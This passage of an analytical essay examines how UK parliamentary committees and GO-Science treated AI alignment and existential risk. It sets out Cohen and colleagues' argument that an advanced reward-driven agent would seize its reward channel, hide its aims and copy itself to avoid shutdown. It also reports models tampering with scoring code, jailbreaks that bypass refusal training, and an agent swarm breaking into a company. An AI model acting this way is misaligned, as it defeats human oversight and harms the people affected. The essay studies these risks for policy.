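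None of the five short versions includes tripwires or shutdown systems, and no AI system in them takes control from people. GO-Science deliberately excluded new government interventions so that officials could test their own policies against each future, but that doesn't explain why the companies in the stories have no shutdown systems. The key findings of Annex C mention "ineffective safety systems" and the difficulty of evaluating general models, but not misalignment. The annex suggests addressing bias, improving skills and strengthening international collaboration as actions governments are unlikely to regret, but it doesn't include alignment research among them.

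GO-Science revised the scenarios with AISI and DSIT and gave alignment more prominence in the new version, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The paper renamed the "safety" uncertainty "security", 16 months after AISI made the same change to its name. But the first question under the new heading is whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended", which is closer to the usual meaning of alignment than the earlier wording about societal values. In a new scenario, "Take-Off", misaligned systems pose severe risks while competitors neglect safety.

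GO-Science's position on existential risk also became firmer. In 2023 it wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat, and in 2026 it wrote that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. It treated the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of the work.

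## The Commons science committee's inquiry into the governance of AI

GO-Science reported its experts' opinions without saying who held them, but anyone can compare what researchers told a select committee with what its MPs later wrote. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI suits this comparison well because its first two witnesses had written a paper together on how AI might become dangerous.

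The committee opened the inquiry in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists an interim report on 31 August 2023, the government's reply that November, and a final report on 28 May 2024. In the interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee set out twelve challenges for policymakers, most about matters such as privacy, copyright and jobs. Alignment research is mainly relevant to two of them. The "black box" challenge is that some models can't explain their results, and the "existential" challenge is that some people think AI is a major threat to human life.

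### What two Oxford researchers told MPs

Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning there, gave evidence on 25 January 2023. The parliamentary documents list Osborne as Michael, but her college, Exeter, uses Maike in its account of the hearing, *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*.

In the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about bias. Osborne answered that biased data was only part of the trouble, because AI pursues the goals people state and not the goals they want (the specification problem). Osborne gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in.

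Cohen described a different failure, using the example of animals trained with treats. A dog will do what its owner likes unless it finds the treat cupboard and can help itself. A bear in the woods would probably take the whole bag by force. Cohen said developers train some AI systems in broadly the same way, which works only while the system can't take over the supply of rewards. He told the MPs that a system much more intelligent than people "could kill everyone". It might take over the supply, then use all the energy it could get to keep control, leaving none for anybody else.

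He also told them how to prevent it. He thought the danger came only from agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world. A system that merely imitated a person would be no more likely to take over the world than the person was. Legislators could therefore ban the dangerous algorithms and keep most of the economic benefit. Regulators could make rules about the design of the algorithms that produce the models, so they wouldn't need to see inside the models themselves.

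### The argument behind the testimony

Cohen and Osborne had published the full argument five months earlier, with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). The paper considers an idealised reinforcement learning agent, which receives numerical rewards, learns how its actions affect them, and chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most. Cohen explained the reasoning step by step in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

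He began with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so nobody has to worry about measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Its developers hope it will learn to improve the world.

But the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, respectively. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly, so more training of the same kind can't show which is right.

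The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen went through five in the interview, and Towards AI's summary of the paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, includes the other.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
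3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the box model.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest that it was possible to win.

A test could be as simple as holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If the box model were right, the reward would be 0.6. But the reward reaches the agent through the camera, so it would be 1, and the agent would reject the box model.

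Some invented numbers show when the test is worthwhile. Suppose the agent gives the camera model a probability of p and expects N more rewards. It can earn 0.6 each time by behaving as intended or, if the camera model is right, 1 each time by controlling what the camera sees. Leaving aside the cost of gaining that control, the expected benefit of the test is

p × (1 − 0.6) × N.

The agent loses at most one reward by running the test, and a reward can't be more than 1. If p is 1 per cent and there are 1,000 rewards to come, the expected benefit is 4, so the agent should run the test. If p is one in a billion and there are five rewards to come, the expected benefit is 0.000000002, so it shouldn't.

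An agent could therefore be safe because it looks only a few steps ahead or because it hardly considers the camera model. Cohen thinks a chess program is safe for the second reason, because the hypothesis that it earns rewards for winning at chess is far simpler than one involving planet Earth and a computer that somebody could tamper with.

An agent that has accepted the camera model can't just leave the paper in place, because people would notice and switch it off. It would do better to stop them from interfering, and then to guard against rarer interruptions, such as a comet. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million would still be an improvement, and its objective gives it no reason to save energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues concluded that people would be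 left without the energy to grow food.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument is theoretical and depends on its assumptions. The most basic objection, which the podcast's hosts raised, is that training an agent with rewards may not produce an agent that pursues reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned points, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but few people try to have as many as they can.

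Cohen's first assumption partly answers this. A habit may be enough for a narrow task, but an agent that has to succeed at unfamiliar tasks needs to work out what earns reward in each one. This argument is more convincing for an agent that keeps receiving rewards after release than for a model whose training has finished.

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem through the agent's design, as Hutter had already done with a related problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how an agent might rewrite the program that calculates its reward, and compares this to experiments in the 1950s that stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains with electrodes. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing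 by changing the function. That remedy wouldn't stop the agent with the camera, which gives the function false information without changing it.

Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. He and his colleagues discussed several other remedies, including agents that imitate people, avoid risk, or consider only the immediate reward. They had concerns about each but did not argue that every advanced AI system would be lethal.

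One of the podcast's hosts thought it would be easier for the agent to alter its own code than to take over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would still expect people to shut it down the next day, so altering the code would not be enough. The host was not fully persuaded.

Two Conservative MPs raised simpler doubts. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen answered that a system much more intelligent than people would avoid raising suspicion while they could still switch it off, and might first copy itself to another machine. Metcalfe thought this unrealistic. Aaron Bell was reminded of the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen said that academics who looked closely at CERN had stopped worrying, whereas looking closely at AI had made the danger seem more real. His own work had followed that pattern, but others who had looked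 closely at AI still disagreed.

In 2025, METR found models tampering with their scoring code, which is some evidence for a mild version of the argument. The models had found a limited way to get reward without doing the task as intended, but that is still far from taking over the world to protect their source of reward.

### What survived in the interim report

The committee quoted Cohen once in its passage on existential risk. He had asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. If all countries understood this, he said, none would race to press it. The committee quoted this but left out his treat cupboard analogy, which explained why he thought advanced AI might resemble such a button. The Independent included the analogy in its report of the hearing.

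The passage also omits Cohen's practical proposal. The committee ended its quotation after his remark about the button. In the transcript, his next sentence is that countries could write rules against the dangerous designs and still benefit from safer ones. The passage then discusses the diplomatic and technical difficulty of reaching a shared understanding, without mentioning that he had suggested what countries might agree to.

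The likely reason is that the committee treated existential risk as a question of national security. In the heading, the committee says that if AI might threaten human life, governance needs to provide "protections for national security", and in the passage it quotes a former National Security Adviser on military doctrine. The Mars button and Osborne's suggestion that controls on nuclear weapons could be a model for AI both fit that subject, but an explanation of how a machine learns from rewards does not.

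The committee also heard about security from Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. She wrote a submission with Richard Moulange, a researcher at Cambridge. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises the submission's three recommendations: the UK should have experts outside the regulators who could find gaps in regulation, should consider broader rules that anticipate extreme risks, and should work with other countries. The committee's passage on existential risk takes only the examples of danger from the submission: new biological or chemical weapons, unintended military escalation and weaker nuclear deterrence.

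Elsewhere the committee recommended an analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, which resembles CLTR's first recommendation. Other witnesses may have asked for the same thing, so it is unclear whose idea the committee took up.

The interim report has 13 notes on the existential challenge and seven on black boxes, none of which cites published alignment research. The table lists the sources that come closest, including the 2023 extinction statement, which is not research.

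| Note | Source | What the committee used it for | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Osborne, oral evidence | Asking how far AI should be able to explain itself | Unsolved problem |
| 148 | Whittlestone and Moulange, written evidence | Examples of threats to security | Illustration of a risk, outside the four usual roles |
| 151 | Extinction statement | Showing that researchers and developers had warned of existential risk | One side of a dispute |
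| 152 | Osborne, oral evidence | Saying that such warnings could come true, and that nuclear controls offer a template | One side of a dispute |
| 153 | Cohen, oral evidence | Arguing that countries wouldn't race if they understood the danger | One side of a dispute |

Whittlestone's evidence concerned policy more than alignment, so a strict count of witnesses on alignment would include only Cohen and Osborne. Note 153 refers to the transcript passage about the Mars button, but the passage about the treat cupboard, 16 questions earlier, is a better clue to their paper.

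The committee also made Osborne's testimony appear to be a comment on the extinction statement, which came out four months later. Osborne did tell MPs that the "bleak scenario" was realistic, so the committee didn't misrepresent that opinion.

More strangely, the committee's passage on bias quoted Osborne's warning that a system trained on biased data "will faithfully reproduce that bias", but did not mention the specification problem, which she explained in the same answer. She used her story about the dog in the Seine there to explain that unbiased data would not be enough.

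On the other side, the committee quoted the government's view that existential risk had a low probability, a Meta executive who thought the subject crowded out other discussions, and a journalist who compared it to bad science fiction. None of the three addresses the argument about rewards. As in DSIT's discussion paper, the disagreement is reported without identifying which step of the argument people dispute.

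The committee thought nobody should regard the technology as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument requires only an agent that plans, not a sentient one. Osborne had told the committee that AI was defined partly by its ability to act on people's behalf. The MPs were right that ChatGPT in 2023 mostly responded to prompts, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that worked through long tasks with little supervision.

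### Officials on the science behind the summit

On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, the committee questioned Matt Clifford and Emran Mian, two of the people behind it. Clifford had been the Prime Minister's representative, and Mian was a director general at DSIT. The committee's interim report had quoted Clifford's warning that AI could soon be capable of killing many people. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs that the risk of people misusing existing models, for cyberattacks for example, was relatively low. He expected much more powerful models in 2024, and said that even their creators could not tell in advance what they would be able to do.

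Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Clifford to define safety. The first part of Clifford's definition was what powerful systems can do and who has access to them. The second was how far a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. Alignment was therefore half of the official definition of safety, at least for the summit, though Clifford didn't refer to any research on it.

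The Frontier AI Taskforce had opened the summit's roundtables by presenting its early findings, including work on how far AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. Mian told Butler that much of this work had not been peer reviewed and that the researchers knew it. He also said there was a lot to learn about evaluation itself, and gave this as one reason for public funding.

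One presentation showed that a model gave less ambitious advice if the user seemed to be working class. Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, and Mian promised a response. His account suggests that the delegates at Bletchley heard new findings on loss of control before other scientists had checked them or MPs could read them.

Clifford also described the access that companies had agreed to give the new AI Safety Institute. Its researchers would test models in the form the public would use. They had not asked for full access to the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, because these tests did not require it. Most interpretability research does require access to the weights, so under the agreements the institute could examine what a model did but would have much less chance of finding out why. The agreements were not binding, and Clifford acknowledged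 that a company could in theory withdraw the next day.

### Models that nobody can explain

In its interim report, the committee presented opinions about black-box AI models without choosing between them. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, said it was "a counsel of despair" to assume that future models would inevitably be unexplainable. Medical researchers in Birmingham thought explanations were desirable but not essential if a product was proven safe and effective. The committee cited a law firm, Burges Salmon, for the technical claim that better models are likely to be less explainable, and it cited no interpretability research for any of these points.

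Nine months later, in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee recommended accepting that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and checking their outputs instead. This is close to the despair Shadbolt had objected to, although the committee's recommendation covered only some models.

"Will remain" is a bold prediction about the future of interpretability research. Elsewhere in the summary the committee wrote, more cautiously, that a model's reasoning "may be strictly unknowable". Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published the same month, was a reason to say that such models had not yet been explained, rather than that they could not be. The committee could hardly have taken account of work that new, and the features Anthropic had found did not fully explain the model's decisions.

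Checking outputs is a sensible policy for many uses. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with later biopsies without understanding how the model reached them. Metcalfe had suggested something similar to Cohen in January 2023, when he asked whether repeatable results could replace explanations. Cohen thought they could in some settings, but that tests would be little help in judging whether a system might do something catastrophic. A system planning to take control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed.

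On the same morning, MPs had heard a more ordinary objection from Manish Patel, who runs a healthcare AI company. He described software that was getting excellent results at finding breast cancer in scans. Its outputs looked right, and only when its developers analysed how it reached its decisions did they find that it was looking at one corner of the image, where the diagnosis was already printed. Testers could have caught the fault by using scans without the printed diagnosis, but they would have needed to think of doing so. Patel was retelling another company's experience, so the story is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows how one can pass a test.

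The committee's solution also required testers to have access to the models. In its final report, the committee called it a "major concern" that, according to press reports, the AI Safety Institute was struggling to get access to new models before their release. If those reports were right, the government's main body for testing frontier models could not check the outputs of new models until the public was already using them.

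### The final verdict and the government's reply

On the existential challenge, the committee concluded that the risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should focus mainly on the present. The Lords committee's February 2024 report reached a different verdict. Cohen had told the MPs that there was a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and that it might take 60, which is compatible with their view. But he thought the uncertainty was a reason for governments to prepare for the early date, because they would have no second chance if superhuman AI arrived and they weren't ready.

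The committee published the report six days after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and addressed its recommendations to whoever won. Labour won, and its government replied with *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report instead of the expected two. The committee's verdict on existential risk, as worded in the summary, contained no specific action for the new ministers to accept or refuse. Kyle's letter to the committee's new chair, six weeks after the reply, shows that he had not ignored the subject.

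## The Lords committee's report on large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and told ministers that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". This was a firmer line than the Commons committee took nearly four months later, when it decided that existential risk "should not be ignored".

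The committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, wanted to know what large language models (LLMs) would do over the next three years. It questioned 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It began chapter 5, on risk, by warning that some organisations may have an interest in exaggerating or minimising the danger.

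The committee graded security risks by severity, using the government's National Risk Register. A "moderate" risk might kill 41 to 200 people, while a "catastrophic" one might kill more than 1,000 or cost tens of billions of pounds. Existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, was a separate category.

The committee then listed five ways LLMs could cause harm. The last was loss of control, for example when a highly capable machine pursues objectives that people haven't noticed or that conflict with their wellbeing. This is misalignment, though the committee gave it only a clause. Its sources were DSIT's discussion paper and three written submissions.

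### Near-term security

The committee expected LLMs to act as a "force multiplier" over the next three years for people who already meant harm. It expected minor to moderate effects on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. This assessment fits the testimony on cyberattacks well. Chris Anley, of the security company NCC Group, said the company had seen little or no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it handled, and that its own research showed only small gains for attackers.

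Developers use alignment techniques to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The committee wrote that most models' safeguards are "not robust and can be circumvented". To support this, it cited a news article about GPT-4 giving advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu. It also cited Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation and had said that 85 per cent of the disinformation prompts his company tried got past safeguards.

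Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a fuller explanation at the same hearing, on 19 September 2023. According to the transcript (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023), he described RLHF as a trainer saying "Bad dog" whenever the model answers a question it shouldn't, until it stops. But researchers, including his own group, had found that a particular string of gibberish placed before the question would bypass this training, as would a picture of the Eiffel Tower with changes too small for people to see. The model could evidently still answer the forbidden questions, and had only been trained not to in the usual circumstances.

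### Catastrophic risk

The passage on catastrophic risk has 16 notes.

| Note | Kind of source | What the committee cited |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | Government paper | The 2023 paper on generative AI and security to 2025 |
| 218 | Research paper | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in its web version |
| 219 | Oral and written evidence | Two questions from the September hearing, and submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and DSIT |
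| 220 | Research paper | A study of whether LLMs give people access to dangerous biotechnology |
| 221 | Research paper and think-tank report | An LLM equipped with chemistry tools, and AI in the life sciences |
| 222 | Forum post | Speculation about a breakthrough at OpenAI |
| 223 | Government paper | The same paper as note 217, on automated hacking |
| 224 | Research paper | Kinniment and colleagues' tests of AI agents |
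| 225 | Research paper and written evidence | The same tests, and the Alan Turing Institute |
| 226 | Think-tank paper, magazine article and government guidance | LLMs in intelligence and military planning, and the security of infrastructure |
| 227 | Oral evidence | Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser |
| 228 | Written evidence | OpenAI |
| 229 | News article | A failure in air traffic control in 2014 |
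| 230 | Oral evidence | John McDermid, an expert on safety-critical systems |
| 231 | Oral evidence | Russell |
| 232 | Oral evidence | Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI |

Only two of the research papers have much to do with alignment. The committee cited the *Overview* for the statement that there are threats "of varying plausibility", but did not mention that one of these is AI escaping human control. It treated Kinniment and colleagues' tests as establishing that agents able to roam the internet, break into systems and improve themselves did not yet exist, though capability leaps were possible. This finding concerns what models can do, not their goals.

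The clearest use of alignment research is Russell's testimony in note 231, which presents alignment as an unsolved problem. He doubted that anyone could overcome the biggest safety problems without fundamental changes in design. Nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which LLM developers can't do. He thought existing methods failed because developers were trying "to make AI systems safe" after building them instead of trying "to make safe AI systems". McDermid made a similar argument from engineering. Aviation companies design software so that they can find faults quickly, and engineers found the fault behind the 2014 failure within 45 minutes. He didn't think this kind of analysis was possible yet for LLMs and wanted it to be a research priority.

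This testimony probably influenced the committee's recommendations. The committee asked AISI to set out ways of encouraging developers to build systems that are "safe by design" instead of concentrating on "retrospective guardrails", which is very close to Russell's distinction. But readers would have trouble finding the research, because Russell didn't name the papers and the committee left out his mention of the Eiffel Tower, the best clue to one of them.

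The committee judged catastrophic risks "not likely within three years", though it could not rule them out. It cited its evidence in note 219, attached to an earlier sentence where it wrote that most of the evidence suggested they were "less likely" in that period. The committee didn't explain how it got from "less likely", which could mean only that a catastrophe is less probable than a phishing campaign, to "not likely", which is a judgement about the catastrophe itself.

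The oral evidence in note 219 supports neither. It consists of questions 22 and 23 at the September hearing, which were about existential risk and what LLMs would need to pose one. No witness estimated in their answers the chance of an event that killed 1,000 people, over three years or any other period. Three of the five written submissions came from companies that develop LLMs, and the committee had warned about the interests of such organisations. The companies may have been right, but data or a forecast would make the note stronger.

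McLean told the committee that scientists understood the warning signs for a pandemic but that nobody had spelled them out for the more catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI wrote that scientific measurement of these risks was still "nascent". The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted AISI to publish an assessment of warning signs, and of the engineering pathways to catastrophe, as an immediate priority. The request was sensible, but in the meantime people who don't know what the warning signs would look like can't take much reassurance from not having seen any.

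### Open models

Anyone can download and alter an open model. Google DeepMind told the committee that users can circumvent any safeguard in an open model, and that nobody can reverse the spread of its capabilities. This limits what alignment training can achieve, because a user with a copy of a model that refuses every dangerous request could train it to comply. The committee noted that some open models took six hours and a few hundred dollars to train on rented computers.

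The committee described the security risk as credible, without giving a probability or time span, but thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It said closed models wouldn't eliminate the risk either, because hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might leak them. It asked AISI to develop ways of tracking models after release and to consider when publishing a model's weights is safe.

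### Existential risk

The committee discussed existential risk in seven paragraphs with 13 notes. In its main scenario, people gradually hand over control to systems they don't understand, or an AI system pursues goals that are "not aligned with human welfare", or both.

| Note | Kind of source | What the committee cited |
|---|---|---|
| 243 | Oral evidence and government paper | Russell and DSIT, on how people might lose control |
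| 244 | Parliamentary report | A Lords committee on AI in weapons |
| 245 | Public statement | The 2023 statement on extinction |
| 246 | Research paper, magazine article and US government fact sheet | Deaths and damage from nuclear war |
| 247 | Research paper | Biological extinction and the value of preventing it |
| 248 | Oral evidence | Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere |
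| 249 | Oral evidence | Russell, on what LLMs lack |
| 250 | Government paper | DSIT, on forecasts of human-level AI |
| 251 | Written evidence | The Oxford Internet Institute |
| 252 | Oral evidence | Owen Larter of Microsoft |
| 253 | Government paper and news article | DSIT and Reuters, on experts who are worried |
| 254 | Oral and written evidence | Arnav Joshi, a lawyer, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
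| 255 | Written evidence | Kairoi, a company |

The two research papers in this table are about nuclear war and biosecurity. The committee used them to show how many people an extreme disaster could kill, and cited no study of how AI systems acquire goals. It cited alignment research only indirectly, through DSIT's discussion paper, which it cited three times. A peer would have to look up that paper and follow its notes to learn why an AI system might have the wrong goals.

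Russell was the only witness in the passage who explained why there might be a danger. He told the peers that the most commonly cited failure is a system that pursues an objective to its logical conclusion, with results its designers would hate, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. Later in the hearing, he added that people don't know what they have left out of an objective until it is too late. The committee reduced this specification problem to the clause about goals that are not aligned.

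He also described dangers that don't require superintelligence. Fairly simple learning algorithms that set prices in a market will learn to keep them high together, without communicating. Similarly, chatbots that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make countries more hostile to one another until they went to war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour peer, said this "frightened the life out of me". The committee used neither example in this passage, though the pricing one is based on research and only the war is conjecture.

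The committee used Russell's main reason for thinking LLMs were not yet dangerous, that they couldn't make and carry out long-term plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might look 60 to 80 moves ahead. But for a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, looking 70 steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People first decide to go to a meeting and later work out which foot to move. Russell said nobody really knew how to make AI do this, and that a system that could would be both far more useful and far more dangerous. Note 222, on catastrophic risk, cites a forum post about combining LLMs with systems like AlphaGo. The post is a weak source, but it is about the ability Russell thought was missing, and the committee didn't connect the two.

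Blunsom, also a professor at Oxford, took the other side. The committee quoted him as not seeing "a strong existential risk from large language models", but this was only part of his sentence. In the transcript, he said he saw no risk strong enough to need a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He was also talking about LLMs, and had declined to go through all the ways that AI in general might threaten humanity. Russell said he "would not completely disagree" with him about LLMs as they then existed, but the two differed over what might come next.

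In the committee's account, the other sceptics said less about the science. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute thought that existing capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. Larter expected AI safety to mature further. The committee cites Joshi and Andreessen Horowitz for the complaint that the subject distracted people from more immediate risks, and Kairoi for the complaint that it distracted them from opportunities, but neither complaint bears on how likely the danger is.

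### How likely, and by when

The committee thought it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise in the next three years, and "highly likely" that none would in the next ten. It also gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)", with no end date. It gave no percentages, but all three phrases appear on the intelligence analysts' scale that GO-Science reproduced. On that scale, "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" means at most 5 per cent.

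On that reading, the judgements contradict each other. An 80 to 90 per cent chance of no existential disaster within ten years means a 10 to 20 per cent chance of one. The chance of one ever happening must be at least as high, so it can't be "remote". Worry about a 10 per cent chance of extinction would not be exaggerated either. The committee presumably used "highly likely" in its everyday sense, as GO-Science seems to have done with "highly unlikely".

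The only number behind these judgements comes from DSIT's discussion paper. The committee wrote that some surveys gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others considered it unlikely. If an existential disaster would require human-level AI, the calculation is

P(disaster by 2035) = P(human-level AI by 2035) × P(disaster by 2035, given human-level AI by then).

If the chance of human-level AI is 10 per cent, the chance that it leads to disaster can't be more than 10 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if half of such cases ended in disaster, and 0.1 per cent if one in 100 did. Alignment research is largely about how likely human-level AI would be to cause disaster, and the committee cited no estimate of that. The 10 per cent limit assumes that disaster requires human-level AI, but people might hand control of nuclear strategy to a less capable system.

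The three-year judgement depends on what Blunsom and Russell said about LLMs in 2023. Their informed opinions were reasonable grounds for thinking that extinction wasn't imminent, but they give much less support to a judgement about a decade. The committee quoted Russell as unable to say "with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" to overcome the shortcomings of current systems. Immediately before that, he had said that some of his colleagues thought people might have "as little as five years to figure out what to do". Russell himself was more cautious, but the committee didn't tell its readers that anyone held this view. That is an important omission, because five years from the hearing is September 2028, well within the committee's decade.

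The three-year period in the committee's report ends in February 2027, and the ten-year period ends in 2034. By October 2026, no publicly known AI failure had met the committee's definition of a catastrophe. But the agents that the committee had said did not yet exist looked much closer. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that in July 2026 a swarm of its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

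### Societal risk

The last part of chapter 5 covers harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. DSIT had treated discrimination by a biased model as an alignment problem, but the Lords committee treated discrimination and alignment separately. Its main research source was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues, which it cited for the point that training data can carry prejudices into a model. DSIT had also cited Bender, but as a critic of worries about existential risk rather than for her research.

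Irene Solaiman, of Hugging Face, came close to describing the specification problem when she told the committee that complex social issues were difficult, "and frankly impossible", to quantify. If developers can't measure fairness, they can't simply train a model to maximise it. The committee asked AISI to develop techniques for reducing societal harm, and again preferred ethical design from the outset to guardrails added later. It gave no probability for any of these harms, some of which were already happening.

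### Was the focus too narrow?

The committee had three main reasons for wanting the government to change course. One was that near-term harms needed faster action. Another was the risk of regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A large AI company that persuades ministers its products are dangerous might win safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The third was that without commercial strength and academic excellence, the UK would miss opportunities, fall behind its competitors and have little influence over international norms.

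Others had made similar complaints. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quoted Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calling the emphasis on existential risk at Bletchley "misguided".

The argument about capture is a good reason to check what companies say about danger, including when they play it down. Blunsom's employer sells LLMs, Larter worked for Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, so all three had reasons to downplay the risks. The argument about near-term harms is stronger, since the committee had evidence that some of them had begun, but it doesn't show that alignment work was getting in the way of addressing them. Although the committee complained about a narrow focus on safety, it also wanted much more safety work, including mandatory tests for high-risk models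 and more AISI research on catastrophic risks.

The government's spending also gives the complaint little support. In the response that Donelan (2024) sent to Stowell, the government said it had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI since 2014. Of this, £1.5 billion was for computing and £100 million, or less than 3 per cent, was for AISI. The committee may have meant ministers' attention more than their money, and the summit had certainly drawn a lot of attention to safety.

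### The government's reply

The government published *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* on 2 May 2024. The response dealt with all 14 of the committee's findings on risk together. The government said it took potentially catastrophic risks very seriously, and that a new AI Risk Register would cover both catastrophic and immediate risks. AISI's first evaluations would look at misuse, societal harms and loss of control.

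Donelan and her officials neither accepted nor disputed the committee's judgement that existential risk was exaggerated. They kept loss of control in AISI's first round of work, which suggests that they didn't intend to drop the subject. But in the section on risk they did not commit to publishing the assessment of warning signs that the committee had called an immediate priority. They agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough in the long run, but refused to "rush to regulate" before they understood the risks better.

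The committee's public reaction was mostly about copyright and market competition. In *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, it called for more action on both, and Stowell called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". On 16 May, six days before Rishi Sunak called the election, Donelan (2024) wrote again to assure Stowell that the government's approach was balanced.

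### The debate of November 2024

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had taken office. Stowell defended the call for a change of emphasis, according to the House of Lords' record, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She wanted better early warning of catastrophe, but said that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". She still supported mandatory tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models, because rules that caught too many companies would stifle new ones.

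Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, objected that the committee had given existential risk only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs. The passage on existential risk is that short, but the 13 paragraphs on catastrophic risk cover some of the same ground, including self-improving agents. He made a better objection to the committee's reasoning. The committee had written that it hoped concerns would decline as understanding grew and responsible development increased. "I am not happy to rely on hope," he said, because there would be no second chance after an extinction.

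Strasburger compared precautions to fire insurance, an idea he took from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal. The committee had put the death toll of a biological extinction at more than seven billion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing seven billion people amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, seven times the number of UK deaths the committee counted as catastrophic. On this view, ministers should pay for protection even if the committee was right that the chance was remote. But the same calculation would justify insurance against almost any disaster someone can imagine, so Strasburger needed a reason to think this one was more than imaginary. He relied mainly on a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, who had told him it was "a good time to be 76".

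Two Labour peers shared some of Strasburger's worry. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that ministers had taken too narrow a view. He also thought AI could cause human extinction and wanted regulation to address that risk. Griffiths recalled that he had disagreed when Wooldridge, the committee's adviser, urged it at the outset to concentrate on the positive.

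Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, replied to Strasburger by describing the views of three AI researchers. Yann LeCun of Meta had called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis wanted a middle way. Vallance cited no research, and the middle position isn't necessarily closer to the truth. He said that the government's central AI risk function must consider in the long term whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge.

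He also promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models, while defending voluntary testing by AISI as the right approach. Fourteen months later, in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a minister told peers that the government was backing an AISI alignment project that would distribute up to £15 million (House of Lords, *AI Systems*, 2026).

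## Briefings by POST and the parliamentary libraries

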